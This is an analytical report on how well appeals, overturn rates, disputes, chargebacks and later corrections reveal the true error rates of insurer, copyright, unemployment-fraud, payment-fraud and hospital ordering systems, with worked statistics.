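Overturn rates for 2025 are lower than the 2024 figure but not comparable with it. In KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the individual policies sold through HealthCare.gov. The Medicare Advantage figure covers only non-urgent requests to six insurers, and KFF weighted it by membership, not by number of appeals. Kaiser Permanente, which reversed 40%, therefore has a large effect on the average even though its members appealed only 1.6% of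 denials in 2024. The new disclosure rules also don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so a reported rate of 0% could mean that an insurer rejected every appeal or received none.

### Expert review of a random sample

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials to estimate how many were wrong (*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, 2022). The sample came from denials issued between 1 and 7 June 2019 by 15 large insurers, which covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members. It contained 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials, in which an insurer refuses to pay for care that a patient has already received. After the inspectors removed ineligible cases, 247 prior authorization denials and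 183 payment denials remained.

Specialists in medical billing compared each denial with Medicare's coverage rules and, for denied payments, the insurer's billing rules. Where the answer depended on medical need, a doctor read the records, and the inspectors counted the service as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed. The inspectors then checked whether the insurer had reversed the denial by the time they asked for the files, three months after the decision. The table gives their estimates with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

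| | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 13.3% (8.9–19.3) | 18.1% (11.7–26.8) |
| Wrong and reversed within three months | 2.8% (1.4–5.7) | 6.3% (3.0–12.9) |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the sensitivity of a reversal as a signal of error. The rounded figures in the report's text give about 23% (3/13) for prior authorization and about 33% (6/18) for payments. The estimated numbers of denials behind those percentages give 21% (343 of 1,631) and 35% (10,140 of 28,949). By either calculation, nearly four in five wrong prior authorization denials and about two in three wrong payment denials were still in place after three months.

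Both sensitivities are imprecise because they rest on only 30 wrong prior authorization denials, of which 9 were reversed, and 26 wrong payment denials, of which 11 were reversed. The inspectors do not publish confidence intervals for the ratios, but a rough reconstruction from their sampling weights gives about 10% to 40% for prior authorization and 15% to 60% for payments, so the difference between the two could easily be chance. Weighting also lowers the prior authorization figure from 30% (9 of 30) to 21%, because the inspectors took fewer cases from the biggest insurers, so each of those cases counts for more, and none of the nine reversals appears to have come from the two insurers that issued the most denials.

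Some insurers discovered their mistakes and reversed the denials while preparing files for the inspectors, a step that ordinary operation doesn't involve. The inspectors left these reversals out because they could not know whether the insurers would have made them anyway. They describe the excluded reversals as a small number of cases, but leaving them out greatly changes the result for payments. Their case list shows one such reversal among the 30 wrong prior authorization denials and 12 among the 26 wrong payment denials. Counting them would have raised the number of reversed payment errors from 11 to 23 of 26, making reversals look like a nearly complete record of payment errors.

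One of the 12 involved a claim for $108 of physical therapy. The insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for the provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer investigated and found that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. A single reversal can therefore be far more useful to the operator of an automated system than to an office where people make isolated mistakes, provided that somebody looks for the cause.

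The payment denials are also the sample's closest examples of automated error, because the inspectors traced 16 of the 26 to faulty claims software. Providers had already won reversals in 9 of those 16 cases, compared with 2 of the other 10. These numbers are too small to establish a difference in reversal rates. If there is one, a likely reason is that providers could often prove a software error, for example by sending a screenshot of the insurer's authorization.

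Repeated requests for payment did not always succeed. One insurer denied payment six times for a heart operation it had authorized, and another kept denying an ambulance claim that the provider resubmitted six times. Both insurers reversed their denials only after the inspectors asked for the files. Counting repeated claims would have flagged these cases much earlier than counting reversals.

### How many reversals expose an error

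The sample also allows a rough estimate of how many reversed denials were wrong in the first place. According to KFF's 2024 analysis, people appealed 7.5% of prior authorization denials in 2019, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those, or at least 6% of all denials. The inspectors found that 2.8% of denials were both wrong and reversed. Together, these figures give the following estimates for 1,000 denials.

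| | Reversed | Not reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 28 | 105 | 133 |
| Not wrong | 32 | 835 | 867 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

On these figures, a reversal has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 28/60, or 47%, and a false-alarm rate of 32/867, or just under 4%. However, the 60 comes from all insurers over a full year, while the 28 comes from 15 insurers over one week. The 28 also has a confidence interval of 14 to 57, so the PPV could be anywhere from 23% to 95%. The table is still good enough to show how large an error could come from confusing one rate with another. In the same year, the overturn rate on appeal was above 80%, insurers reversed about 6% of all denials, and experts judged about 13% of denials to be wrong.

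About half of the reversals, then, may have concerned denials that were correct when the insurer made them. The usual explanation is that a doctor sends an incomplete request, the insurer refuses it, and the doctor appeals with the missing test results. KFF mentions this possibility in both of its analyses. Such a refusal is not a true error as defined here, because a reviewer would have to judge it on the information the insurer had at the time.

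But a refusal reversed after new documents arrive may still have been wrong when it was made. In one sampled case, an insurer refused a scan for an 81-year-old woman with cancer of the womb. Her doctor sent more information, appealed and won five weeks after the first request. The inspectors' panel found that the first request had already contained enough information to justify the scan. An insurer classifying its own reversals would probably have attributed this one to late paperwork.

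Whether a denial counts as wrong also depends on which rule the reviewer applies. In 17 of the 30 wrong prior authorization denials, the insurer had relied at least partly on its own clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI. The inspectors counted these denials as wrong because original Medicare would probably have covered the service, but acknowledged that, under the guidance then in force, they could not tell whether the Medicare agency would have allowed some of the denials. Any allowed denials would not count as errors, but the inspectors had too few cases to estimate how far that would lower the 13%. Since 2024, a rule has barred insurers from being more restrictive than original Medicare, so a refusal that was arguably permissible in 2019 could be a clear error today, and the 13% may no longer be accurate.

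UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, recently audited its medical policies, but the audit gives no newer figure. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the audit found minor problems in how the company develops its criteria but did not evaluate how the company applies them.

### Who appeals, and when insurers give way

An error can be reversed on appeal only if someone appeals. People presumably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which would push the overturn rate above the error rate. They must also be able to wait, and some groups appeal more readily than others. Waiting is hard for a patient in a hospital bed who needs a place in a nursing facility. Patients who appealed refusals of such places waited six days on average for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to *New Government Reports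 Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, a statement by the facilities' trade association, AHCA/NCAL, based on the inspector general's data. Families who take the patient home instead of appealing don't appear in the appeal statistics.

The inspector general published two reports on these refusals in June 2026, using data from 19 insurers for June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers two kinds of care that are more intensive and more expensive. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the appeal rates. The last column of the table is the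 product of the two before it.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Denials of nursing care look more than twice as bad as the other two kinds by overturn rate, but all three are fairly close by the share of all denials reversed. We would expect this pattern if the strongest cases are appealed first, since a larger share of appeals would then succeed where fewer people appeal. But the same pattern could arise if insurers are less willing to fight appeals that cost less to concede. According to KFF, the average Medicare payment in 2023 was $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay and $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital.

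Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, reports that insurers issued about 13,500 denials, received 2,445 appeals and reversed 2,313 of the appealed denials (95%). The inspectors reasonably conclude that insurers had refused some patients necessary care, and they are reasonably concerned about the denials nobody appealed. But the data provide very little information about how many of those unappealed denials were wrong. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if all the unappealed ones were correct, to 99%, if all of them were wrong. The inspector general plans to review a sample of case files, which could narrow this range.

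UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing-facility appeals, roughly a thousand, and reversed 99.7% of them. The other insurers together must have reversed about 91%, so the high overturn rate was not due to UnitedHealth alone. But with a rate as high as 99.7%, UnitedHealth either was wrong in almost every contested case or had stopped defending its denials.

When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF points out that the insurer's quality rating suffers if the reviewer disagrees, so the insurer may prefer to concede. Only 18% of denials are appealed, so an insurer could concede every appeal and still leave 82% of its denials in place.

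Automatic outside review of upheld denials might explain why Medicare Advantage had higher overturn rates in 2025 than the other two markets, which lack it. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that the prospect of review leads insurers to look at appeals more carefully. That would make reversals more accurate, but concessions made only to protect a rating would make them less accurate, and the overturn rate does not distinguish between the two. Outside review also cannot be the whole explanation, because UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, where such review is not automatic, and Medicare Advantage insurers reversed only 36% of appealed long-term hospital denials.

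A good argument for taking appeals seriously despite these problems comes from the inspector general's 2019 sample, in which insurers reversed all seven of the wrong prior authorization denials that anyone appealed. They reversed two more after less formal contact, one of them after a conversation between doctors. This evidence suggests that appeals work well for people who use them, and that wrong denials stand mainly because nobody appeals. If so, an insurer could catch more of its errors by making appeals easier.

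With only seven cases, though, the true success rate for such appeals could be as low as about 60%. A perfect record on wrong denials also doesn't show how many correct denials insurers reverse. If appeals became easier, reversals would rise even if insurers made no more mistakes. Something like this may have happened between 2019 and 2024. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5% while the overturn rate stayed above 80%, so the share of all denials reversed rose from roughly 6% to 9%. The appeal data alone cannot show whether insurers' decisions got worse.

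### Content ID and the claimant's silence

YouTube's Content ID is much closer to a fully automated system. It compares uploaded videos with material that copyright owners supplied and, when it finds a match, makes a claim on the owner's behalf. The system handled 2.2 billion claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, a news report on YouTube's figures. Uploaders disputed 0.54% of the automated claims, and more than 65% of all disputes ended in the uploader's favour. If that success rate applies to the automated claims, uploaders successfully disputed about 0.35% of them.

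If all 2.2 billion claims had been automated, 0.35% would mean nearly 8 million successful disputes in one year. The percentage is nearly useless as an estimate of the error rate because it comes without an independent review of the undisputed claims. Assuming every successful dispute exposed an error, the error rate would be about 3.5% if one in ten wrongly claimed uploaders had won a dispute, and 35% if only one in a hundred had.

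Uploaders have several reasons not to dispute a mistaken Content ID claim. Copyright owners chose to earn money from the video in more than 90% of claims, which usually leaves it online. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* tells uploaders that a claim does not bring a copyright strike and usually has no effect on their channel. Someone who never expected to earn anything from a holiday video loses little if the advertising revenue goes to a record company, though a mistaken claim is serious for a professional whose income depends on the video.

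A successful dispute also does not necessarily mean that the claim was wrong. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant makes the first decision on a dispute. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or ask YouTube to remove the video, and the claim expires if the claimant does nothing. TorrentFreak reports that uploaders typically win because claimants release the claim or fail to answer in time. A claimant may stay silent because the claim was wrong, or because checking it would have cost more than the video was worth.

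A claimant who upholds their own claim is not a neutral judge, so a failed dispute is weak evidence that the software was right. The software can also correctly match a song that the uploader has a licence to use. That match is an error only if the rule concerns the right to use the song rather than its presence.

Uploaders disputed 1.13% of claims that people made manually, about twice the rate for automated claims. This does not establish that people make twice as many mistakes as the software. TorrentFreak suggests that human involvement triggers more complaints, which may be true. People may also make manual claims in harder cases that the software cannot match, or against more valuable videos whose owners are more willing to dispute a claim.

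### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system, which accused people of unemployment fraud, is unusual because the state later reviewed the decisions that nobody had appealed. The state had commissioned the software when it was deep in debt to the federal government. According to the University of Michigan (2024), the state's auditor had found that the unemployment agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed for more than three years to collect fraud penalties. The new system replaced these mistaken approvals with false accusations of fraud.

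Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported a 92% error rate because the state auditor had found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings stood. This is the same mistake as treating reversed appeals as reversed denials, but here the figure was nearly right. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the agency first reviewed 22,427 findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud. In the later review of unappealed cases, it reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone.

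When almost every decision is wrong, even a badly skewed sample will contain mostly wrong decisions. But the overturn rate can be about as high when errors are fairly uncommon. The table compares the Michigan figures, including cases that investigators had also handled, with the 2019 figures for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage. It assumes that the auditor's 8% applies to all 4,955 findings that went through appeals.

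| | Medicare Advantage denials | Michigan fraud findings |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions appealed | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Appeals overturned | over 80% | 92% |
| All decisions reversed on appeal | about 6% | 6.7% |
| Decisions wrong, according to review | 13% | about 72% |

The first three rows are nearly identical, but the error rate in Michigan was more than five times as high. Appeal figures like these can therefore come from a system that is wrong about one time in eight or one that is wrong most of the time.

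Independent experts judged the Medicare sample, while Michigan's agency reviewed its own findings. The two reviews also answered different questions. The State of Michigan explained that in most of the reversals in the later Michigan review, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. An earlier progress report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found that only 5% of reversals involved no overpayment. So the people wrongly accused of fraud had usually still been overpaid. Along with the missing notices, this could help explain why so few people appealed. Someone who knows that she owes some money back may not realise that she can contest the fraud finding and the penalty that comes with it.

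However, definitions alone do not explain differences this large, and the appeal data did contain a warning. Michigan's administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions across all kinds of cases in the year to September 2016. The state attributed reversals partly to facts that people had not given the agency before the hearing. New facts could surface in any kind of case, so they do not easily explain why the computer's fraud findings failed on appeal more than twice as often. An overturn rate is a poor estimate of how often a system errs, but when it is far higher than the rate for other decisions before the same judges, the operator has a strong reason to review the cases that nobody appealed.

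## Chargebacks and disputed payments

When a system wrongly approves a thief's card payment, the thief will not appeal, so the operator has to rely on the cardholder to dispute it. A *chargeback* is a payment that the cardholder's bank takes back from the merchant after such a dispute. Companies that screen payments for fraud often count chargebacks to measure how much fraud they let through, and train their software on the same records.

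Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Card payments also grew over those years, so the increase does not show that a larger share of payments went wrong.

### From approval to chargeback

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy headphones online. The shop's fraud model rates the order as low risk and approves it with no person looking, the cardholder's bank authorises the payment, and the shop sends the headphones. The case then becomes a chargeback in five steps:

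1. The cardholder sees the charge on her statement and does not recognise it.
2. She reports it to her bank.
3. The bank decides whether the card network's rules allow a dispute and files it under a reason code.
4. The shop's payment processor takes the money back from the shop and tells it about the dispute.
5. The shop accepts the loss or contests it with evidence, such as a record of the customer logging in and having an earlier order delivered to the same address.

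Visa sorts its reason codes into fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes, which cover problems such as missing or faulty goods. A fraudulent purchase of headphones made without presenting the physical card would fall under code 10.4. If a shop charged a customer twice for one order, she could use code 12.6, for duplicate processing, even though nobody had stolen her card.

According to *Visa Chargeback Reason Code 10.4*, a guide for merchants by the payment company RapidCents, Visa's April 2026 rules give the bank 120 days from the date Visa processed the payment to file a dispute under code 10.4. Elavon's *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes* gives 120 days from the transaction for Mastercard's main code for unauthorised payments. Disputes over missing goods can come much later because, under Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*,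 the 120 days start when the cardholder expected delivery, up to a limit of 540 days after processing.

As of July 2026, merchants have 30 days to respond to a dispute under Visa's rules and 45 under Mastercard's, according to Redo's *The four chargeback time limits, and which one actually binds you*. Payment processors need some of that time, and one of them, Adyen, allows merchants only 9 days for Visa disputes in the US and Canada. If a merchant contests a Visa fraud dispute, the cardholder's bank has 30 days to reply, according to Elavon, and the case can then go to Visa for a ruling.

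Few cases receive that much scrutiny. Mastercard's *Chargebacks* (2026) found that consumers win almost 90% of disputes. Mastercard, which sells dispute-prevention services, sponsored the report, and the research firm Javelin wrote it. Javelin surveyed 100 executives at US card issuers and 200 at large US online and subscription merchants in September 2025, and added data from its consumer research. Merchants reported spending an average of $128 on each chargeback, often more than the value of the purchase, so a merchant may accept a dispute it believes to be false. Banks also have a reason to side with their customers, since 67% of issuers said cardholders used their cards more after winning a fraud dispute. A successful chargeback is therefore weaker evidence of error than a reversal by someone who has examined the case.

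### Fraud that produces no chargeback

Some cardholders never read their statements or overlook small charges. Nobody has a good figure for the fraud they miss, because bank records and surveys of disputes only cover cases where somebody noticed a problem. Measuring it would mean going through a random sample of statements with the cardholders.

Even when the cardholder reports the fraud, the merchant may refund the payment before it becomes a chargeback. Banks send fraud notices to the card networks, and payment processors can pass them on to merchants. Adyen explains that such a notice is not a dispute and takes no money from the merchant, but suggests considering a refund to avoid a chargeback. ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026) describes a stage at which merchants can settle a Mastercard case before the formal process begins. Merchants have a reason to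 settle early, because Visa can place those whose ratio of fraud and disputes exceeds 1.5% in its monitoring programme, according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026).

Figures in the Mastercard report suggest, as a rough estimate, that about 8 in 100 disputes end with the merchant refunding or replacing the purchase. Only 25% of consumers contact the merchant first. Of those, 44% get an answer that settles the matter, 31% get a refund or replacement, and 25% continue to a chargeback. The estimate covers disputes of every kind, and the share for fraud is probably lower because people who suspect fraud are more likely to go straight to the bank. The estimate also leaves out refunds that merchants make after a fraud notice.

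In other cases the bank bears the loss. If the shop used 3-D Secure, which lets the bank check the buyer's identity during an online purchase, the bank usually cannot charge a fraudulent payment back to the merchant. If a thief gets through that check, the bank knows about the fraud, but it does not appear in the merchant's chargeback records. Banks also settle some small disputes with valued customers as a courtesy, without pursuing the merchant.

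The share of fraud that shows up in chargebacks depends on how the merchant takes payments and how quickly it gives refunds. A shop that introduces 3-D Secure could see its chargebacks fall even if its own model approved as many stolen cards as before. Counting fraud notices and fraud-related refunds as well would recover many of the missing cases, but not those that the cardholder never reported.

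### Chargebacks without fraud

In *first-party misuse*, also called friendly fraud, the real cardholder makes a purchase and later disputes it as unauthorised. Some do this to avoid paying, and others have forgotten a subscription or do not recognise the merchant's name on the statement. The Mastercard report counts both as friendly fraud. The customer's motive does not matter when judging a fraud model, because in both cases the buyer was the cardholder, as the model had predicted.

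The best-known figures on how common friendly fraud is come from companies that sell remedies for it. RapidCents, which sells payment processing, cites Visa research in which merchants identified 18% of fraud disputes as friendly fraud. Visa sells tools for preventing and contesting such disputes, and the merchants were judging disputes that had cost them money. In Javelin's 2018 survey, merchants reported considerably more friendly fraud than card issuers did, though the two groups' figures were closer in 2025.

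Visa also found that 35% of surveyed cardholders had at some time mistaken a genuine charge for fraud. This suggests that honest confusion is common, although the figure is a share of people rather than disputes, and many of them may have realised their mistake before reporting it. Visa claims that its Order Insight service, which provides details of a purchase, stops 40% to 45% of confirmed first-party misuse disputes at participating merchants. This also points to confusion, because someone who is deliberately cheating would have less reason to drop a dispute when reminded what they bought.

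Disputes over goods and billing are easier to separate from fraud because they have their own reason codes. Elavon, a payment processor, reports that the main Mastercard fraud code accounted for 41% of its Mastercard chargebacks in 2024. If 18% of those were first-party misuse, a figure taken from a different group of merchants, then thefts under that code made up only about a third of all its Mastercard chargebacks (0.41 × 0.82 = 34%). The full share of thefts was probably higher, because Mastercard has other fraud codes. Still, an operator who treated every chargeback as fraud that its model missed would be wrong in a large share of cases.

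Counting only chargebacks with fraud codes helps, but Stripe's *Chargeback reports* warns that a code records what the cardholder told the bank. A rise in fraud code 10.4 could mean more theft, or that customers find it hard to cancel a subscription and dispute the payments instead.

Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 scheme is meant to identify first-party misuse by comparing the disputed payment with earlier ones that the cardholder did not report as fraud. If details such as the customer's account, device or delivery address match, the merchant may avoid liability. In Datos Insights' *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (2025), which Visa's merchant-services business hosts, 93% of merchants using the scheme called it effective or very effective at avoiding financial liability. This rating doesn't measure whether the scheme correctly identifies who made the payment. If a teenager bought games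 on a parent's tablet, for example, the details could closely match those of the parent's earlier purchases.

The scheme also affects trends in fraud chargebacks. In October 2025, Visa began automatically qualifying US payments for it through Visa Secure, its version of 3-D Secure. Since 24 October 2026, according to RapidCents, the earlier payments can also come from more than one merchant. Before crediting its fraud model for a fall in fraud chargebacks after either date, a merchant would have to check how many disputes the scheme had blocked.

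A chargeback for a real theft is good evidence that the payment was fraudulent, but it does not establish that approving the payment was a true error in the sense used here. If the thief had the right card number, security code and address, and nothing about the order was unusual, a competent reviewer with the same information would have approved it too. To judge the approval, someone has to look at the order as it appeared at the time.

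### Wrongly declined payments

Only an approved payment can lead to a chargeback. If the model declines a genuine customer, there is no payment to dispute. This is a case of selective labels. A model can therefore reduce its chargebacks by declining more payments. Suppose two models each screen the same 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and 80% of the frauds they approve lead to a chargeback.

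| | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments approved | 40 | 20 |
| Genuine payments declined | 40 | 420 |
| Decisions that turned out wrong | 80 | 440 |
| Chargebacks for fraud | 32 | 16 |

The strict model has half as many chargebacks but more than five times as many wrong decisions. It may still be the better choice for a shop that loses far more from a theft than from a lost sale, but the shop cannot tell without estimating the number of lost sales, which is 420 here.

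One substitute is to look for customers who try again after a decline. If the second attempt succeeds and no chargeback follows, the first decline was probably a mistake. This method misses everyone who gives up or shops elsewhere, and it may miss people who switch to another card or device, because the shop cannot link the two attempts. It also produces false alarms. Someone who mistypes a security code and then corrects it will succeed on the second try, although declining the first was right. Thieves also try again, with a smaller amount or another stolen card, and if the second attempt succeeds and the cardholder never notices, the shop will wrongly count the first decline as a mistake.

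A customer's call to the bank can be stronger evidence, since the bank can check the caller's identity and ask whether the payment was genuine. But the shop that lost the sale may never hear about the call. If the shop's own model blocked the payment before sending it to the bank, the bank may have no record of a decline and can only tell the customer that the card is working. Many people will not call if they have another card with them. A customer who has fallen for a scam may also believe the payment is genuine and tell the bank so.

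The most informative substitute is to approve a small random share of the payments the model would decline and see how many lead to fraud chargebacks. This does not depend on customers complaining about declines. For example, if the model would decline 10,000 payments, the shop could approve 200 at random. If 60 lead to fraud chargebacks, the shop would estimate that the other 140, or 70%, were genuine. With a sample of 200, chance alone could put that figure off by about six points in either direction.

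This estimate has the same faults as the chargebacks it is based on. If only 80% of frauds lead to a chargeback, the 60 chargebacks represent 75 frauds, and the share of genuine payments drops from 70% to 62.5%. First-party misuse would bias the estimate in the other direction. The cardholder's bank may also decline some of the 200 payments, and the shop learns nothing further about those. The shop will probably also refuse to accept the payments that look riskiest, so it can't check whether the model is right about them.

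The test costs money because the shop knowingly accepts some fraud. The shop can limit the loss by approving fewer expensive orders, as long as it records each order's chance of approval and gives more weight to orders with a lower chance when it calculates the result. But with only a handful of expensive orders in the sample, the estimate for them will be very uncertain.

### How the IEEE-CIS dataset labels fraud

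Much public research on payment fraud relies on labels that come from chargebacks. One of the most widely used datasets, IEEE-CIS, contains records from the payments company Vesta. The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society released it in 2019 for a contest on the data-science site Kaggle. The labelled part contains about 590,000 online payments, of which about 3.5% are labelled as fraud. Researchers still use it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), for example, tests methods for monitoring fraud models on it.

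Vesta's staff explained the labelling rule on the contest's forum:

- If the cardholder reported a chargeback, the payment counts as fraud.
- Later payments linked to it through the user account, email address or billing address also count as fraud.
- If neither applies after 120 days, the payment counts as legitimate.

The 120-day cut-off matches the usual limit for filing a fraud dispute, so a payment that reaches it without a chargeback will rarely get one afterwards. The label can still be wrong. Vesta acknowledged that a fraudulent payment would count as legitimate if the cardholder was unaware of the fraud or reported it too late. It thought these cases were a negligible share, but conceded that it had no way of knowing about them.

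The rule on linked payments catches some frauds that nobody reported. If a thief uses a stolen card five times and the cardholder disputes only the first payment, the rule can label the other four correctly, but it misses the first four if she disputes only the last. The rule can also turn one mistaken dispute into several false fraud labels. If a customer forgets about a subscription, disputes the March payment as unauthorised, and then remembers and keeps the service, her payments for April, May and June share her email address with the disputed one, so all four genuine payments get a fraud label. The same could happen to the victim of a real theft who continues to shop from the same account with a replacement card.

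Chris Deotte and Konstantin Yakovlev, who won the contest, worked out which payments probably came from the same customer. They found that fewer than 1% of customers with several payments had both fraud and legitimate labels, so they treated the task largely as finding fraudulent customers instead of fraudulent payments. This was a sensible way to win, but a shop needs to know whether a particular payment is fraudulent, even when the customer has a long and honest history.

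Scoring a model on these labels measures how well it predicts that someone will report a payment, or that the payment will share an account or address with an earlier reported one. How far this differs from detecting fraud depends on what share of the fraud labels belong to genuine buyers and what share of all frauds are labeled, and the dataset contains neither number. Suppose, for illustration, that 18% of the roughly 20,700 fraud labels belong to genuine buyers, and that the remaining 17,000 are 80% of all frauds. Then another 4,250 frauds are labeled legitimate. A perfect fraud detector would flag all 21,250 frauds and nothing else, but when scored against these labels, 20% of its flags would count as false alarms and it would appear to miss 18% of the fraud.

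The contest ranked entries by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random payment labelled fraud a higher score than a random payment labelled legitimate (with ties counting as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and matching the labels perfectly gives 1. Under the assumptions above, a perfect fraud detector would get about 0.91 if it gave every fraud one score and every genuine payment another. The winning entry got about 0.946. It may have scored higher than the perfect detector by learning which genuine customers were likely to dispute a payment and which frauds were likely to go unreported.

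## Corrections made later by someone else

Operators can learn of some mistakes without a complaint. When the shop's accountant matches payments against orders at the end of the month, she may find two payments for one order and refund the second. The customer may never learn that the support system's answer was wrong. The refund is a *downstream correction*, in which a later worker, system or user undoes or repairs a result, often without the affected person knowing.

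Unlike reopened tickets, appeals and chargebacks, which usually start with someone who objects to the result, a later correction can start with someone who has no stake in it. It can therefore expose errors that the affected person never noticed or was happy to keep quiet about. But the person making the correction has to come across the result, recognize that it is wrong, and fix it in a way that the operator can trace to the original decision. For example, an accountant who corrects an error with a refund has no reason to open the related support ticket, which stays marked as solved unless someone links the refund to it.

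### Hospital orders cancelled and entered again

The best-validated signal of this kind comes from hospitals, where people make the original decisions. Doctors ordering drugs, scans and tests on a computer sometimes have the wrong patient's record open. The *retract-and-reorder* measure looks for the errors they notice and correct. It searches the hospital's records for orders that a clinician places for one patient, cancels within 10 minutes, and places again for a different patient within the next 10.

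Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, investigated 223 retract-and-reorder events between May and August 2010 and confirmed 170 as wrong-patient orders, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 76.2%. They telephoned the clinicians within hours, according to *Wrong-Patient Retract-and-Reorder (Wrong Patient-RAR) Measure*, an evaluation by the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses healthcare quality measures. Across three health systems, the PPV ranged from 76% to 81%.

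The measure detects far more errors than staff report. Staff at the hospital system NewYork-Presbyterian reported about six wrong-patient orders a year before it adopted the measure. The measure then detected 10,000 in a year, according to *Automated Retract-and-Reorder Measures to Improve Medication Safety*, an article by AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency. The article counts all 10,000 as errors. With a PPV of 76%, about 7,600 would be actual errors, still more than a thousand times the number staff had reported.

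However, the clinicians who placed the orders make most of these corrections themselves. Adelman's *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations*, the final report of a project that ran from 2017 to 2022, found that they had caught 93% of the confirmed wrong-patient errors. A doctor knows which patient she meant and can recognise the slip on sight, whereas a worker who comes across an automated system's mistake has to work out what the result should have been. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that the search also leaves out computer-generated orders. The 76% is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the same signal would be for automated decisions.

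Voided orders are a closer parallel. Some hospital systems let staff mark a cancelled order as a mistake, even if someone else placed it. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed three studies that checked voided drug orders and found that 70%, 78% and 93% of them were errors. In the study with the highest figure, pharmacists had voided nearly half of the erroneous orders. So corrections by a second person can also have a high PPV, at least when that person is an expert whose job includes checking the work.

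### Harmless corrections and the time limit

Doctors also change orders that were correct when they placed them. A laboratory result may arrive a few minutes later, the pharmacy may not stock the tablet, or the doctor may decide that an equally good alternative is easier to give. Spector and colleagues count all of these as false alarms, which fits the definition of a true error used here. Other false alarms are errors of a different type. For example, if a doctor cancels a duplicate order and then orders the same test for the next patient, the wrong-patient measure has raised a false alarm, even though the duplicate was a mistake.

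The interviews probably understate the PPV somewhat. Some clinicians may be reluctant to admit a mistake, and reviewers who are unsure about an event classify it as a false alarm. Adelman's later interviews took place only during weekday office hours, with whichever clinicians the researchers could reach, so the results may not hold for night shifts.

Adelman's project extended the measure to orders that a clinician cancels and re-enters for the same patient with one detail changed. An order counted only if the clinician cancelled it within 30 minutes and re-entered it within 10 minutes, except in the last row of the table.

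| What changed | Events checked | Confirmed errors | PPV (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 118 | 103 | 87.3% (79.9–92.7) |
| Route, such as oral to intravenous | 108 | 92 | 85.2% (77.1–91.3) |
| Scheduled to as-needed, or the reverse | 51 | 40 | 78.4% (64.7–88.7) |
| Dose, by at least 10% | 279 | 214 | 76.7% (71.3–81.5) |
| Patient | 329 | 212 | 64.4% (59.0–69.6) |
| Patient, cancelled within 10 minutes | 245 | 188 | 76.7% (70.9–81.9) |

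In preliminary tests on a second records system, the positive predictive values were 81% for frequency, 80% for route and 75% for dose. A wrong-drug version was still in development when the project ended.

The last two rows show the effect of extending the time limit from 10 minutes to 30. The extension added 84 events, of which only 24 (29%) were wrong-patient errors. The number of errors found rose by 13%, but false alarms more than doubled, from 57 to 117.

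Late corrections of frequency were much more reliable signs of error. In a preliminary analysis by Spector and colleagues, extending the limit from 10 to 30 minutes added 35 events, and 32 of them (91%) were errors. One likely reason is that pharmacists and other colleagues catch many frequency errors, and orders take time to reach them. A doctor who picks the wrong patient usually notices quickly or not at all, so a later cancellation more often has some other cause. An operator should therefore test the time limit separately for each type of error.

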